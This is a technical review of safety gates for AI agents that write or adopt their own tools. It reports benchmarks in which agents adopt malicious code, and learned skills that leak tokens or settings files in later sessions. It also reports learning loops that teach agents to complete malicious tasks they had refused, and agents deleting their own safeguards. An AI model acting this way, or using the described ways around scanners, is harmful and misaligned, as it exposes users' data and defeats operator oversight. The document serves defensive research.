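With the loop on, the newer models' unsafe rates ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, averaging about 43%. The apparent improvement since 2025 may be partly real, but the test procedures differed. In the later test, for example, the agent chose from the three saved tools whose descriptions best matched the task. Each model's rate also rests on only 25 cases, so a single case changes it by four percentage points.

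### Adopting outside code

Agents did much worse with other people's code. Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into eight popular GitHub projects to make 371 samples, then gave an agent the text of each sample and asked it to turn the project into a tool. The best of the six models tested refused 27 of the 371 samples (7.28%), and the worst two refused one each.

The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt telling the agent to judge the project's safety first and refuse if it was unsafe. Refusals rose from 7.28% to 69.0% with Qwen3-235B, and from 2.70% to 68.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Qwen3-235B still accepted 115 malicious projects. Every project in the test was malicious, so the test did not measure how often the same instruction would make an agent refuse harmless ones.

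Liu and colleagues tried a similar safety reminder on ten of their newer models, covering outside code and the reuse of saved tools. The table shows six of those models.

| Model | Malicious projects adopted | Adopted with reminder | Unsafe reuse of own tools | Unsafe reuse with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 2.7% | 56% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 3.1% | 40% | 40% |
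| GPT-5.2 | 83.7% | 20.8% | 24% | 20% |
| Qwen3-max | 94.1% | 64.5% | 44% | 36% |
| Kimi K2 | 88.2% | 86.8% | 40% | 52% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89.0% | 89.2% | 52% | 44% |

Gemini 3 Pro adopted the most malicious projects without the reminder and the fewest with it. It could evidently recognise the code as malicious, but rarely used that ability without the reminder. The reminder had almost no effect on Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS. As with a sandbox trial, an operator therefore needs to test such a reminder on the model in use.

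The reminder helped much less with the agents' own tools, lowering the average unsafe rate over the ten models from about 43% to 35%. A likely reason is that an agent can spot malicious code by reading it, but nothing in the text shows that a check is missing.

### How an unsafe habit enters a skill

A saved skill can also carry unsafe behavior from one user's request into another's. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a Git hook, a script that runs automatically at certain points in a programmer's work on a project. A user asks a coding agent to write a hook that sends the project's local settings files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard convention. Many tasks later, someone sets up a new copy of the project and asks only for the standard hooks. The agent follows the saved skill, and the new copy's settings go to the outside address too.

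To measure this, the researchers wrote 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternates three blocks of malicious tasks with three blocks of related harmless ones, then ends with three more harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers wiped everything except the skill library after each task, so an earlier task could affect the last three only through a saved skill. They tested 21 combinations of four agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw and the open-source agent Hermes) and six methods for turning experience into skills, all with MiniMax-M2.7 as the underlying model.

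The sequences cover three ways an agent can pick up the habit. In eight, a harmful procedure has an ordinary label, as with the standard hooks, and later tasks use the label in its ordinary sense. In another eight, the harmful and harmless versions of a job differ only in how much data they touch or what access they have, and the saved skill can leave out that distinction. The other nine teach a whole chain of collecting, processing and sending data, but the later tasks need only part of the chain.

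All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 then did harm there. On average, 13.1% of the new session's tasks ended in harm, compared with 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones. The rate varied widely by learning method. It was between 25.3% and 30.7% on every agent with EvoSkill and zero on every agent with SkillOpt, although SkillOpt did write some very general unsafe skills on OpenClaw, which the agent never retrieved.

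With EvoSkill, Claude Code completed 80% of the malicious tasks, up from 56% without any learning. EvoSkill learns from failures, and the benchmark treats an uncompleted malicious task as a failure, so when the agent refuses, EvoSkill writes a skill to help it do better next time. Another method, SkillsVote, learns from successes, and the benchmark treats a completed malicious task as a success. This scoring is harsh, but an operator who lets user satisfaction decide what an agent learns creates much the same incentive, because users who ask for something harmful are satisfied when they get it.

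The experiment shows that a skill can cause harm in a session where nobody asks for it, but the rates do not measure how common the problem is in ordinary use. Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, and the researchers built the sequences around patterns that had already produced an unsafe skill or a harmful later task.

### The capability ratchet

In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey of security risks, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) make the more sweeping argument that self-written tools create a "capability ratchet", because capabilities only accumulate, additions cannot in practice be undone, and they compound as tools combine. If all three premises hold, one mistaken approval is permanent and grows more dangerous with every tool that follows.

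The survey supports the first premise with an argument, but no measurements of how tool libraries grow or shrink. It argues that selection favours more capable agents, so nothing pushes in the other direction. Yet it also warns that selection removes safety tools, such as input checks, because they slow the agent down. The two claims are compatible if the ratchet applies to what an agent can do, since deleting a check can expand that, but not if it means that the library only ever gains tools.

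Mao and colleagues report that some libraries have pruning built in, such as Hermes, whose maintenance program marks skills as stale after 30 days and archives them after 90. They also tested a system that revised and retired OpenClaw's skills using only information about their usefulness. It cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 8.0% of tasks and raised the share of tasks completed from 53.3% to 72.0%. Contrary to what the survey's account would predict, selecting for usefulness seems to have disabled or removed many of the dangerous skills, perhaps because a skill that does something nobody asked for is often a poor skill as well.

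The evidence on reversibility is just as thin. Lin and colleagues state that neither OpenClaw nor Hermes lets skills expire, which conflicts with the 30-day and 90-day rules, though the two papers may describe different versions of Hermes. Their main experiment fed Hermes 40 attacks through the process that turns its experience into skills, and Hermes saved all 40 to disk. This does not show that an operator would be unable to delete the harmful skills. The survey itself notes that changes to text can be reversed, unlike changes to a model's weights.

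Deletion cannot recall data that has already left, or remove copies that other agents have taken. Unsafe steps can also spread within a library, because some learning methods merge new experience into old skills. AutoSkill, one of the methods Mao and colleagues tested, keeps the earlier versions when it merges skills, so an operator can restore one, but only after working out which version first contained the unsafe step. An agent that wrote a tool once can also write it again, so deleting the tool may leave the agent's reach almost unchanged. Deletion does improve the agent's disposition. Without saved skills, the agents in those tests did almost no harm on the same final tasks.

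The third premise has the best theoretical support, because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. The survey cites an earlier test in which even the safest agent had potentially severe failures 23.9% of the time, but this is weaker support because the test used fixed sets of tools and so could not show risk compounding over time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that additions interact, since they found that individually safe updates can cause failures when combined.

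One result points against compounding. When Mao and colleagues varied the number of malicious tasks for two of their combinations, harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no such tasks to 35.3% after three, but only to 41.3% after nine. The size of the first increase is uncertain because the 16.0% baseline is oddly high compared with 1.5% in their other control, but the later tasks still added less than the first ones. The later tasks repeated the same kind of harm instead of supplying new parts to combine, so this result does not directly test compounding.

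The ratchet therefore fairly describes systems with no provision for deleting tools, but not self-written tools in general. Removing tools is in one respect easier to manage than adding them, because any subset of a safe set of tools is also safe. An operator can let tools expire automatically without reviewing the ones that remain. The exception is a tool that acts as a safeguard, which should not expire just because it has not been needed for 90 days.

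### A library that audits before it saves

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working gate that checks tools before they are saved. Its system, EVOLVE, writes guardrail tools, small programs that inspect what another agent is about to do and return "true" if they detect a risk. When EVOLVE meets a new kind of risk, it writes a tool for it and merges that tool with a similar one from its library, if there is one. It then runs the result in a sandbox, and a language model audits the code for ten types of weakness, such as letting an attacker inject commands or storing sensitive information as plain text. If the tool fails, the auditor repairs it and checks it again, for up to three rounds. EVOLVE discards a tool that still fails.

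To test the audit, security researchers who had not worked on EVOLVE examined tools without knowing the auditor's verdicts. For each of three benchmarks, they examined 120 tools from before the repairs and 120 from after.

| Benchmark | Vulnerable before repair, of 120 | Vulnerable after repair, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| RJudge | 32 | 10 |
| ASSEBench | 29 | 9 |
| AgentHarm | 25 | 7 |

Overall, the share of vulnerable tools fell from 24% to 7%. The initial share was that high even though the prompt for writing the tools had told the model to avoid all ten weaknesses, so checking the finished code worked much better here than asking for good code in advance. The share that gets into the library may be lower than 7%, because the auditor still flagged 25 of the 360 repaired tools. If EVOLVE then discarded those, only six vulnerable tools would remain among the other 335.

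Guardrail tools are much easier to audit than tools that send email or move files, however, because each one takes two pieces of text and returns true or false. A guardrail tool can also be free of coding weaknesses and still be a poor guard. One of the paper's examples searches the agent's planned action for phrases such as "bypass security" and "hide confidential", but many leaks would involve no such words. The audit also checks tools one at a time, so it would miss dangerous combinations if an operator used it on ordinary tools.

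EVOLVE also provides some support for the ratchet's first premise. In one run, its library grew from 21 tools to 84 even though the system merged similar ones. None of its four stages (generation, reuse, audit and refinement) retires a tool that has passed.

### Saving, retrieval or execution

An operator can put a gate where the agent saves a tool, retrieves one, or runs one. Checking tools when they are saved requires the least reviewing, because one review covers every later use. This check is also the most similar to an ordinary registration gate and, like that gate, doesn't catch tools that bypass it.

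Hermes had such a way around in the tests by Lin and colleagues. It scanned skills that a user installed, but by default it did not scan skills that it wrote from its own experience. In one case, an instruction to send a login token to an outside address became a tidy-looking skill with a function called remote_validate_token, which did the same thing. Sending the attacks through the scanned route would have helped very little, since the scanner blocked only one of the 40. (The survey's conclusion credits the scanner with blocking five of eight, without explaining the difference.)

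The survey counts all 40 as blocked because OpenClaw held them as proposals that needed the user's consent. But a user could still approve them, and nobody measured how often that would happen. A busy person is likely to approve a function described as validating a token.

A check at retrieval can take the new task into account, so an operator could notice that a tool for customer records is about to process medical ones. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool when it is saved and having a second model reassess it at each reuse, but they did not test the idea. Mao and colleagues built and tested a similar system, called SafeEvolve. When a new skill is saved, one component marks its risky passages and another deletes or narrows them. If that does not work, the skill still enters the library with its risk score attached, so this step can remove risky content but does not block the skill.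 At retrieval, SafeEvolve ranks skills by usefulness minus risk, and it retires those that repeatedly appear in harmful runs.

| Defence on OpenClaw | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm in new session | Tasks completed in new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve has the lowest rate of harm, but its lead is a single task. It had six harmful tasks out of 150, while SecureClaw, an existing set of rule-based protections for OpenClaw, had seven. The agent also completed far more of its work with SecureClaw. SafeEvolve-UP, a variant that tests a repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it, recovers most of the lost usefulness. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is in keeping unsafe skills from coming back. Removing the retirement step doubled unsafe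 retrievals to 17.3%, and removing the step that deletes risky passages raised harm from six tasks to eleven. The numbers are small, but checks at saving and at retrieval each seem to help.

Only a check at execution can examine the actual call, including the paths inside an archive or the address that will receive the data. It could therefore catch unsafe use of a sound tool, which even a perfect review when the tool was saved would miss. However, this requires a decision on every call, usually without time for a person to think about it.

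Execution is also the only one of the three points that every script must pass. An agent with a code tool can write twenty lines, run them and throw them away. The script never gets a name or a description, and the agent's set of tools $T$ doesn't change, so there is nothing to register. The gate could have covered that script only when it approved the code tool, and meeting the coverage condition then would have meant judging everything the tool could run. SafeEvolve can check a skill only after the task that produced it is over. It cut harm in later sessions by four fifths, but agents still completed 66.0% of the original malicious tasks, compared with 70.4% without it.

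A strict approval gate on saving tools could make this worse. If the gate blocks a tool, the agent can still write the same code again whenever it needs it, and the operator loses the record of the tool and the chance to fix it once for all later uses. Blocking the save therefore does little to reduce the risk unless the code also runs in a sandbox without the access that made the tool dangerous.

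## Whether repeated approvals can keep total risk under a fixed limit

Agents that write or adopt their own tools can send a gate far more proposals than people would, and the gate can make a mistake on each one. Suppose 5% of proposed tools are unsafe and the gate approves 1% of those. Each proposal then has a 0.05% chance of being both unsafe and approved. Over 200 proposals, the expected number of unsafe approvals is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 10%. Over 2,000 proposals, these figures rise to 1 and about 63%.

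In general, let $\pi$ be the share of proposals that are unsafe, $\delta$ the gate's false acceptance rate and $N$ the number of proposals. Then

$$\text{expected bad approvals} = N\pi\delta, \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-\pi\delta)^N,$$

where the second formula assumes that the mistakes are independent. As $N$ grows, the first quantity has no upper limit and the second approaches certainty. A constant error rate therefore limits how fast risk accumulates, but not the total. With the 7.0% miss rate of the best scanner that Yang and colleagues tested, 200 proposals would bring 0.7 bad approvals on average and about a 50% chance of at least one.

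A gate with a constant error rate can still meet a risk limit set for a fixed period, provided someone finds and removes the bad tools. Suppose the gate receives 200 proposals a month and admits an average of 0.1 bad tools a month. If nobody removes them, the expected number installed reaches 1.2 after a year and keeps rising. If each is removed after five months on average, the expected number levels off at 0.5. The expected harm per month then levels off too, but the expected total over the agent's lifetime keeps growing.

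### Showing that an error rate is low

To keep expected bad approvals under 0.1 over 2,000 proposals, the gate in this example would need a false acceptance rate of at most 0.1%, and someone would have to show that its rate is that low. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) calculates that showing a rate of 5% or less takes about 59 separate cases the gate should reject, with no wrong approvals, since a gate with a 5% error rate would get through 59 such cases without a mistake only about 5% of the time. By the same calculation, showing a rate of 0.1% or less takes about 3,000 unsafe tools with no wrong approvals. The large test by Yang and colleagues included 886 unsafe tools.

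The cases must also be independent. In one example from *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, a gate's four wrong approvals all came from repeated runs of the same task. Counting runs gave an upper estimate of 20% for the error rate, while counting tasks gave 37%. The same problem would affect a test on real malicious skills. Of the 341 that Koi found on ClawHub, 335 appeared to come from one campaign, so catching them all would be closer to passing seven independent tests than 341.

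Human reviewers can supply evidence too, but slowly. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) estimates how many approvals people must give before an operator can justify automating them at a chosen error rate. The approvals must be consecutive, so one rejection resets the count. The expected number is 202 for documentation changes and 965 for business logic changes. This may be reasonable for an action that happens several times a day, but an operator who installs one payment tool a year would never collect enough approvals.

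### When pairs count too

A gate that judges every individual tool correctly can still let dangerous combinations accumulate. At the rate estimated earlier for random pairs of ClawHub skills (4.05% before rounding), an agent with 10 tools would have about 1.8 hazardous pairs, one with 20 would have about 7.7, and one with 50 would have about 50.

These pairs are possible routes to harm, and an agent may hold one for years without taking it. The pairs are also far from independent, because many of them share a tool. When Wang and colleagues removed outgoing connections from the capabilities their scanner looked for, the share of flagged pairs fell by 92%. This clustering doesn't change the average number of hazardous pairs, but it makes it more common for an agent to have none. On the ClawHub figures, about 8% of random sets of ten skills would contain no flagged data-exfiltration pair, because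 they would have no skill that makes outgoing connections or none that reads files. If the pairs were independent, the figure would be about 0.04%.

The number of different harms grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. Three of the ten forbidden patterns in the ClawHub study are special cases of shorter ones, and data exfiltration alone appears in 71.6% of the flagged pairs. Once an agent can leak data, a second file reader adds another hazardous pair but no new kind of harm. Part of this slower growth comes from the method, since the scanner can detect only its ten patterns. The extra pairs still add to expected harm, because they may expose more data and still allow a leak after the operator removes one tool.

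For a gate that judges whole sets of tools, the share of unsafe proposals also does not stay at 5%, because a new tool can form a hazardous pair with any tool the agent already has. If pairs were independent, a new tool would form at least one hazardous pair 34% of the time in an agent with ten tools and 56% of the time in an agent with twenty. The same error rate would then produce more bad approvals per proposal as the agent gained tools.

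### Finite risk and unlimited usefulness

A constant error rate adds up without limit, but the total could stay finite if the gate became more accurate fast enough. For example, if the false acceptance rate at the $n$th proposal is $0.01/n^2$, the rates add up to less than 0.017 however many proposals arrive. However, a gate can also lower its false acceptance rate by rejecting more proposals, until it approves nothing.

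Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, states the goal as two conditions. Let $\delta_n$ be the false acceptance rate at step $n$, and let $\text{TPR}_n$, the true positive rate, be the share of safe proposals that the gate accepts at that step. The conditions are

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\text{TPR}_n = \infty .$$

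The first condition leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts anything unsafe. The second requires the gate to keep accepting useful changes forever. Scrivens proves that a gate that classifies proposals by their features cannot meet both conditions if safe and unsafe proposals overlap and $\delta_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1.

The proof starts from a likelihood ratio. For each possible set of features $x$, let $L(x)$ be how many times as common $x$ is among safe proposals as among unsafe ones. If the gate accepts the proposals in a region $A$, and $P^-$ is the distribution of unsafe proposals, then

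$$\delta = \int_A dP^-, \qquad \text{TPR} = \int_A L\,dP^- .$$

To accept many safe proposals and few unsafe ones, the gate needs a region where $L$ is very large. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals of products, limits how much such a region can contribute. For any $\alpha > 1$,

$$\int_A L\,dP^- \;\le\; \Big(\int_A L^\alpha\,dP^-\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big(\int_A dP^-\Big)^{1-1/\alpha}.$$

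The last factor is $\delta^\beta$, where $\beta = 1 - 1/\alpha$ is less than 1. The factor before it can only grow if the integral runs over all proposals instead of just $A$, and the result is a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on where the gate draws its line. Therefore

$$\text{TPR} \le C\,\delta^{\beta}.$$

If $\delta_n = c/n^p$, the bound on $\text{TPR}_n$ is proportional to $1/n^{p\beta}$, and these terms have a finite sum when $p\beta > 1$. For example, if $p = 2$ and $\alpha = 3$, then $\beta = 2/3$ and the terms are proportional to $1/n^{4/3}$. Total useful acceptance is therefore finite if $C$ is finite for an $\alpha$ large enough to make $p\beta > 1$. This condition on $C$ makes precise the requirement that safe and unsafe proposals not be too easy to tell apart.

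Scrivens acknowledges an important exception to this result. A rate such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$ falls so slowly that its sum is only just finite. Raising each term to a power below 1 makes the sum infinite, so the inequality no longer limits useful acceptance. If the features follow bell curves, the best classifier meets both conditions with this schedule, because its true positive rate exceeds $\delta_n$ by a factor that grows faster than any power of $\ln n$. The theorem rules out a large family of schedules, but it does not prove that classifiers can never combine finite risk with unlimited usefulness.

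### The ceiling for a fixed number of proposals

For operators, who never face infinitely many proposals, Scrivens's other main result is more useful. Suppose the false acceptance rates over $N$ proposals may add up to at most $B$. The greatest possible sum of true positive rates is

$$U^* = N \cdot \text{TPR}(B/N),$$

where $\text{TPR}(\delta)$ is the share of safe proposals that the best possible classifier accepts at false acceptance rate $\delta$. The best plan divides the budget equally, because each further bit of tolerated error buys fewer useful approvals than the last.

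Dividing a risk budget of 0.1 evenly over 100 proposals lets the gate accept 0.1% of unsafe proposals at each step. Suppose the gate gives each proposal a safety score, and the scores of safe and unsafe proposals follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. To let through only 0.1% of unsafe proposals, the gate must set its threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average unsafe score. If safe proposals score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones, the threshold is 2.09 standard deviations above the average safe score, and only 1.8% of safe proposals pass. If they score three standard deviations higher, 46% pass.

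| Separation between safe and unsafe | Useful approvals, 100 proposals | Useful approvals, 10,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 2 standard deviations | 14 | 118 |
| 3 standard deviations | 46 | 1,030 |

In the last column the same budget of 0.1 covers a hundred times as many proposals, so the gate must be a hundred times stricter on each. Scrivens emphasises how slowly the maximum number of useful approvals grows. With one standard deviation of separation and a budget of 1, a million proposals yield at most 87. But the separation matters at least as much as the growth rate. At three standard deviations, an operator who needs fifty tools can get them after little more than a hundred proposals while staying within a budget of 0.1. Scrivens agrees that a classifier may be adequate for a short series of proposals with a large budget.

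Real scanners seem to be nearer the bottom of the table. The error rates of skill-vetter, the best scanner in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, correspond to a separation of about 3.0, or about 2.1 with GPT-5.4 as its model. However, these figures come from a test without ambiguous skills and from gates that missed 5% to 7% of malicious skills. Nobody has shown that the bell curves still fit when the gate may miss only 0.1%. One unusual kind of attack that always scores as safe would push total risk over the budget wherever the operator set the threshold.

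### How far the results apply to tools

Scrivens's theorems concern changes to a model's weights, which can vary continuously, and the paper says they may not apply to discrete changes. Adding a tool is a discrete change, but the inequality itself holds for any features, discrete or not, as long as every feature pattern found among safe proposals also occurs among unsafe ones.

That assumption is plausible for a skill's text and code, because an attacker can copy a legitimate skill and change one address. Yang and colleagues found that access to credentials or local data accounted for 36% of the findings behind wrongly blocked skills. One of those skills, clawcall, makes phone calls for the user. The scanner flagged it for sending its key to the service that had issued the key, which looks nearly the same as stealing the key. The assumption fails for a tool that receives two numbers, returns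 their sum and has no access to anything else. If no unsafe tool fits that description, accepting every tool that fits it uses none of the gate's budget.

The ceiling also does not account for how common unsafe proposals are. It adds up the chance of accepting each proposal if it were unsafe, and separately the chance if it were safe. If only 5% of proposals are unsafe, a budget of 0.1 actual bad approvals over 100 proposals allows a false acceptance rate of 2% instead of 0.1%. With 95 safe proposals, the ceiling rises from 1.8 to about 14 at one standard deviation, and from 46 to about 79 at three. But the operator must then know the share of unsafe proposals and rely on it staying constant, which is risky when attackers can submit as many unsafe proposals as they like.

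Both conditions count acceptances rather than harm, so wrongly accepting a tool that formats dates badly uses as much of the budget as wrongly accepting one that can empty a bank account. An operator could weight each error by the damage it might do and allocate most of the budget to low-stakes tools. This would bring the budget closer to expected harm, but the operator would still need to know how many times each bad tool causes damage.

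### What the experiments add

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifiers as gates for a small neural network, with 240 parameters, that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. At each step, the system proposed a random change to the network's parameters, and the gate had to predict whether the robot would still avoid the obstacles.

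All 18 gates failed to meet the two conditions. A gate trained only once had an average false acceptance rate of 37%, and its false acceptance rates added up to 183.6 over 500 steps. Another gate, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. One network classified its training examples perfectly, yet its false acceptance rates on new proposals added up to 52.

These failures illustrate the problem but are weak evidence for the theorem, because a gate whose error rate does not fall towards zero fails the first condition by arithmetic, whether or not the theorem is right about usefulness. In a further test on artificial data with two standard deviations of separation, the best classifier accepted 86.4% of safe proposals and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and it failed because nobody made it stricter over time.

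The experiments are more informative about separation. In three other simulated robots, it measured only 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations. At 0.09, a gate with 100 proposals and a budget of 0.1 could make at most about 0.13 useful approvals, so it would probably approve nothing. Random changes to a network's weights are much harder to judge from their features than skills are, which is another reason the paper's pessimistic conclusions may not apply directly to tools.

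### Escape through proof

The theorem limits gates that classify proposals by their features. A gate that accepts only proposals it can prove safe has a false acceptance rate of zero, so its total risk stays at zero however many proposals it approves. Scrivens gives an example for the robot. Suppose the current network keeps the robot at least $m$ from every obstacle, and changing the parameters by $s$ moves the robot's path by at most $Ls$. Then any change smaller than $r = m/L$ is safe because it moves the path by less than $m$, so the gate only has to measure the size of the change.

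In the experiment, this gate accepted all 500 proposals, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a full simulation. But the proposals were about thirty times smaller than those the classifiers judged. A typical change of the original size would have been about 21 times the permitted radius, so the gate would have rejected almost all of them. When Scrivens searched for the best network within one of these safe regions, performance improved by about 3%.

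A system can go further by checking its new position thoroughly and then drawing a new safe region around it. Scrivens did this 42 times while fine-tuning a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and detected no safety violations. But $L$ was an estimate with a safety factor of five, so the guarantee holds only if the estimate was high enough. The proof also covers only the safety property that someone has defined, and a stricter set of 50 test prompts caught 20 violations that the original, simpler check had missed.

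Tools have no obvious counterpart to a small distance from a safe network. A proof for a tool would instead have to show that no input can make it break a stated rule. For the archive tool from the previous section, the rule might be that it writes only inside the chosen folder, and the proof would have to cover every possible archive, including those with misleading file paths. It would also have to cover the libraries the tool uses and apply to the exact version that runs. Such proofs are realistic for short programs with narrow jobs, but are not available for a skill's written instructions, whose effects depend on how a model interprets them, or for a remote server whose code the operator cannot inspect. An operator can often replace the proof with an enforced restriction, such as running the tool without a network connection.

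Proving that each tool is safe doesn't prove that their combinations are safe. Like the radius for the robot, the closure calculation provides a guarantee for a set of tools: it never accepts an unsafe set if the combination rules are complete and correct. Its errors come from missing rules rather than a small chance of misclassification at every step, so they don't accumulate in the same way, but one missing rule can affect every later approval.

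### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Another approach to repeated approval builds on Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the chance of ever making a mistake.

The system begins with a lifetime error budget, say 5%. When it has a candidate change, it freezes both the candidate and the current version and sets aside part of the budget. Only then does it collect fresh evidence comparing the two. It adopts the candidate if the evidence is strong enough that a change with no benefit would pass with at most the probability set aside. One possible rule sets aside

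$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

for the $k$th attempt, which is 2.5% for the first, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, the terms cancel when added and the total never exceeds 5%. The chance of at least one mistake cannot be greater than the sum of the chances for each attempt, so it is at most 5% too. This holds however many proposals are bad, and even if later proposals depend on earlier results. Rejected candidates use up budget as well, because each of them had a chance to pass.

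Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure with an image classifier. The first candidate was right on 3,941 test draws that the current version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the current version got right, so the system adopted the candidate. For the second candidate, the counts were 401 and 405, and the system kept the version it had. The demonstration shows that the procedure runs, but two attempts are too few to measure a lifetime error rate.

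The budget guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that every change the system adopts improves the average score on the chosen measure. Wu and colleagues say that this does not limit catastrophic losses or guarantee any progress, and that no budget can correct for a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator. For example, a tool could raise the average score by two points but leak a password once in 10,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs would probably not include a leak, and a single leak would barely change the average.

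A useless change also counts as a mistake under the certificate. In simulations with 40 rounds, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs adopted at least one change that brought no improvement, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when each test used a fixed 5% threshold and no lifetime budget. Almost all of that difference came from changes with no effect. Even with the fixed threshold, at most one run in 2,000 adopted a harmful change.

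The system adopted fewer useful changes with the lifetime budget. When improvements were small, it adopted 0.32 beneficial changes per run, compared with 1.30 with the fixed threshold. Some of this loss was due to the choice of test. At the tenth attempt, the test had a 4.6% chance of recognising a small improvement, while the best possible test with the same 512 observations would have had a 14.6% chance.

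More evidence can make up for a stricter threshold, and the amount needed grows slowly with each attempt. By a formula in the paper, an 80% chance of recognising a two-point improvement requires about 51,000 paired tests at the first attempt, 82,000 at the tenth and 113,000 at the hundredth. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence per attempt is limited in a certain mathematical sense, the system will eventually stop adopting changes. Their bound on how many changes it adopts before then is far too large to be useful in practice, and they don't claim that every system with a lifetime budget must stop adopting changes.

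Wu and colleagues credit earlier work on statistical approval of repeated changes by Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon, who in 2021 studied updates to medical software and a problem called bio-creep. In bio-creep, a regulator accepts a series of versions, each only slightly worse than the last, and the small losses can add up to a large one. A tool gate that allows a little extra risk with each approval has the same problem, even if every decision is correct by the gate's own standard.

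### Error budgets for agents

Two later papers apply such guarantees to agents that change their own prompts, code and tools. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that if the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most, for example, 5%, then with 95% confidence the agent's total improvement is at least the sum of the gains certified at each step. The improvement is in expected reward over all users' tasks, so an adopted change may make some tasks worse. They also find a performance ceiling, because as the agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains become too small for the gate to distinguish from measurement error and possible losses on tasks that used to succeed.

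*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds directly on the Statistical Gödel Machine. Sengupta does not settle whether the guarantee still holds when the agent proposes its own changes, since the agent may learn to exploit weaknesses in the test and each adopted change alters the conditions for the next. The gate may also reject every change indefinitely. Sengupta left the gate out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

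Using a statistical gate can be much better than using none. In *PACE* (2026), agents that adopted every apparent improvement made 13 to 21 changes to themselves per run, and a later audit found that 72% to 100% of those changes had not helped. With any of the statistical gates, agents made fewer than one change per run. This was true even with a simple test that had no lifetime budget, so most of the benefit came from testing properly rather than from the budget.

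*Masked Erosion* (2026) simulated agents that could delete their own safeguards. Each generation gave a gate with a fixed error rate another chance to accept a deletion. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, spreading a lifetime error budget over the generations removed most of this risk, but also most of the small real improvements. In a second environment, OpsSim, the budget helped little because deleting the safeguard really did improve the score, so a stricter performance test could not have prevented these unsafe approvals.

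### Budgeting for unsafe behaviour

An operator could avoid that failure by testing for unsafe behaviour instead of improvement. Suppose the operator wants at most a 5% chance that the gate ever approves a tool that breaks a safety rule in more than 1% of runs. The gate could require each new tool to complete a series of test runs with no violation, and lengthen the series according to the same schedule. The first tool would need 368 clean runs, the tenth 766 and the hundredth 1,216. The runs would use the agent's whole proposed set of tools, to cover combinations.

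The trade-off between risk and usefulness remains. A tool that an operator might find acceptable, one that breaks the rule once in a thousand runs, would pass 69% of the time if proposed first, 46% if proposed tenth and 30% if proposed hundredth. The guarantee also permits every approved tool to break the rule in up to 1% of runs, so the expected harm could still be large if the tools are used heavily. Lowering that limit to one run in a million would take about 3.7 million clean runs for the first tool alone.

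More testing also raises Scrivens's ceiling, which is calculated for a fixed separation between safe and unsafe proposals. Averaging the results of $n$ independent tests multiplies the separation by $\sqrt{n}$. Nine such tests would increase a separation of one standard deviation to three, and raise the ceiling for 100 proposals from 1.8 useful approvals to 46. Independent tests are hard to get, because running the same scanner nine times mostly repeats its mistakes. A skill that waits for a certain date before it steals a password will also pass every test run before that date, even if there are 368 of them.

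## Limits on the whole tool set and on how tools are used together

A risk budget limits how often a gate makes mistakes. An operator can also limit the consequences of a mistake by restricting which tools the agent has together, which of them it sees at each step, and where data from one tool may go next. These restrictions apply to combinations of tools, so they can stop a leak even when every tool was correctly approved.

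### Checking the set at installation

Wang and colleagues propose using the capability scanner from their ClawHub study to check an agent's whole set of skills. When someone installs a skill, the checker adds its capabilities to those the agent already has and looks for forbidden patterns that the enlarged set matches but the old set did not. It blocks the installation if any new match is critical and warns the user if the new matches are less severe. A second mode lists the installed skills that complete each pattern with the new one, so a person can see the reason for the block or warning. On the full collection of 1,520 skills, both modes took less than a millisecond per installation.

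Checking an agent's whole set of skills instead of each pair changes some verdicts. Suppose an agent has one skill that connects to outside addresses, another that writes files and a third that starts programs. The worst pattern any two of them match is "persistent backdoor", which only produces a warning. All three together match "dropper", the pattern for downloading a program and running it, which is critical, so the set-level check blocks them.

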